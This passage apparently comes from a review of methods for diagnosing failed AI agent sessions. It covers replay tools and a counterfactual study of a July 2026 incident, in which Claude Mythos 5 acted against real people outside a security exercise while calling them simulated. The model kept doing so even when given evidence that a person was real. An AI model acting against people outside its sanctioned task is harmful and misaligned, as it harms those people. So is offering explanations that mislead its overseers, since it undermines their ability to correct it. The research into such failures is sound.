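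A recording of a failed session shows investigators what led up to the failure. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) replays recorded outputs and reruns only chosen parts of the agent, so a developer can test a repair against the original sequence of events. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) restores a failed run to the moment before one action, replaces that action, and lets the same agent continue five times. It compares the results with continuations from the original action, because an agent sometimes recovers by itself on a second attempt. The method requires an environment that software can restore exactly, and the paper's simulated online shop is much easier to restore than a company's live systems.

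Järviniemi and colleagues had the full transcript of a real incident from July 2026, in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people outside a security exercise while describing them as simulated. To test whether that mistaken belief explained its behaviour, they edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 facts indicating that one of the people was real and uninvolved in the exercise, then let it continue in a simulation. With more of these facts, the model more often said, when asked directly, that continuing would harm a real person. But even with all 16 it carried on in every session, so the mistaken belief can't have been the whole cause. A public report that merely repeated the model's explanation would have led readers to the wrong fix.
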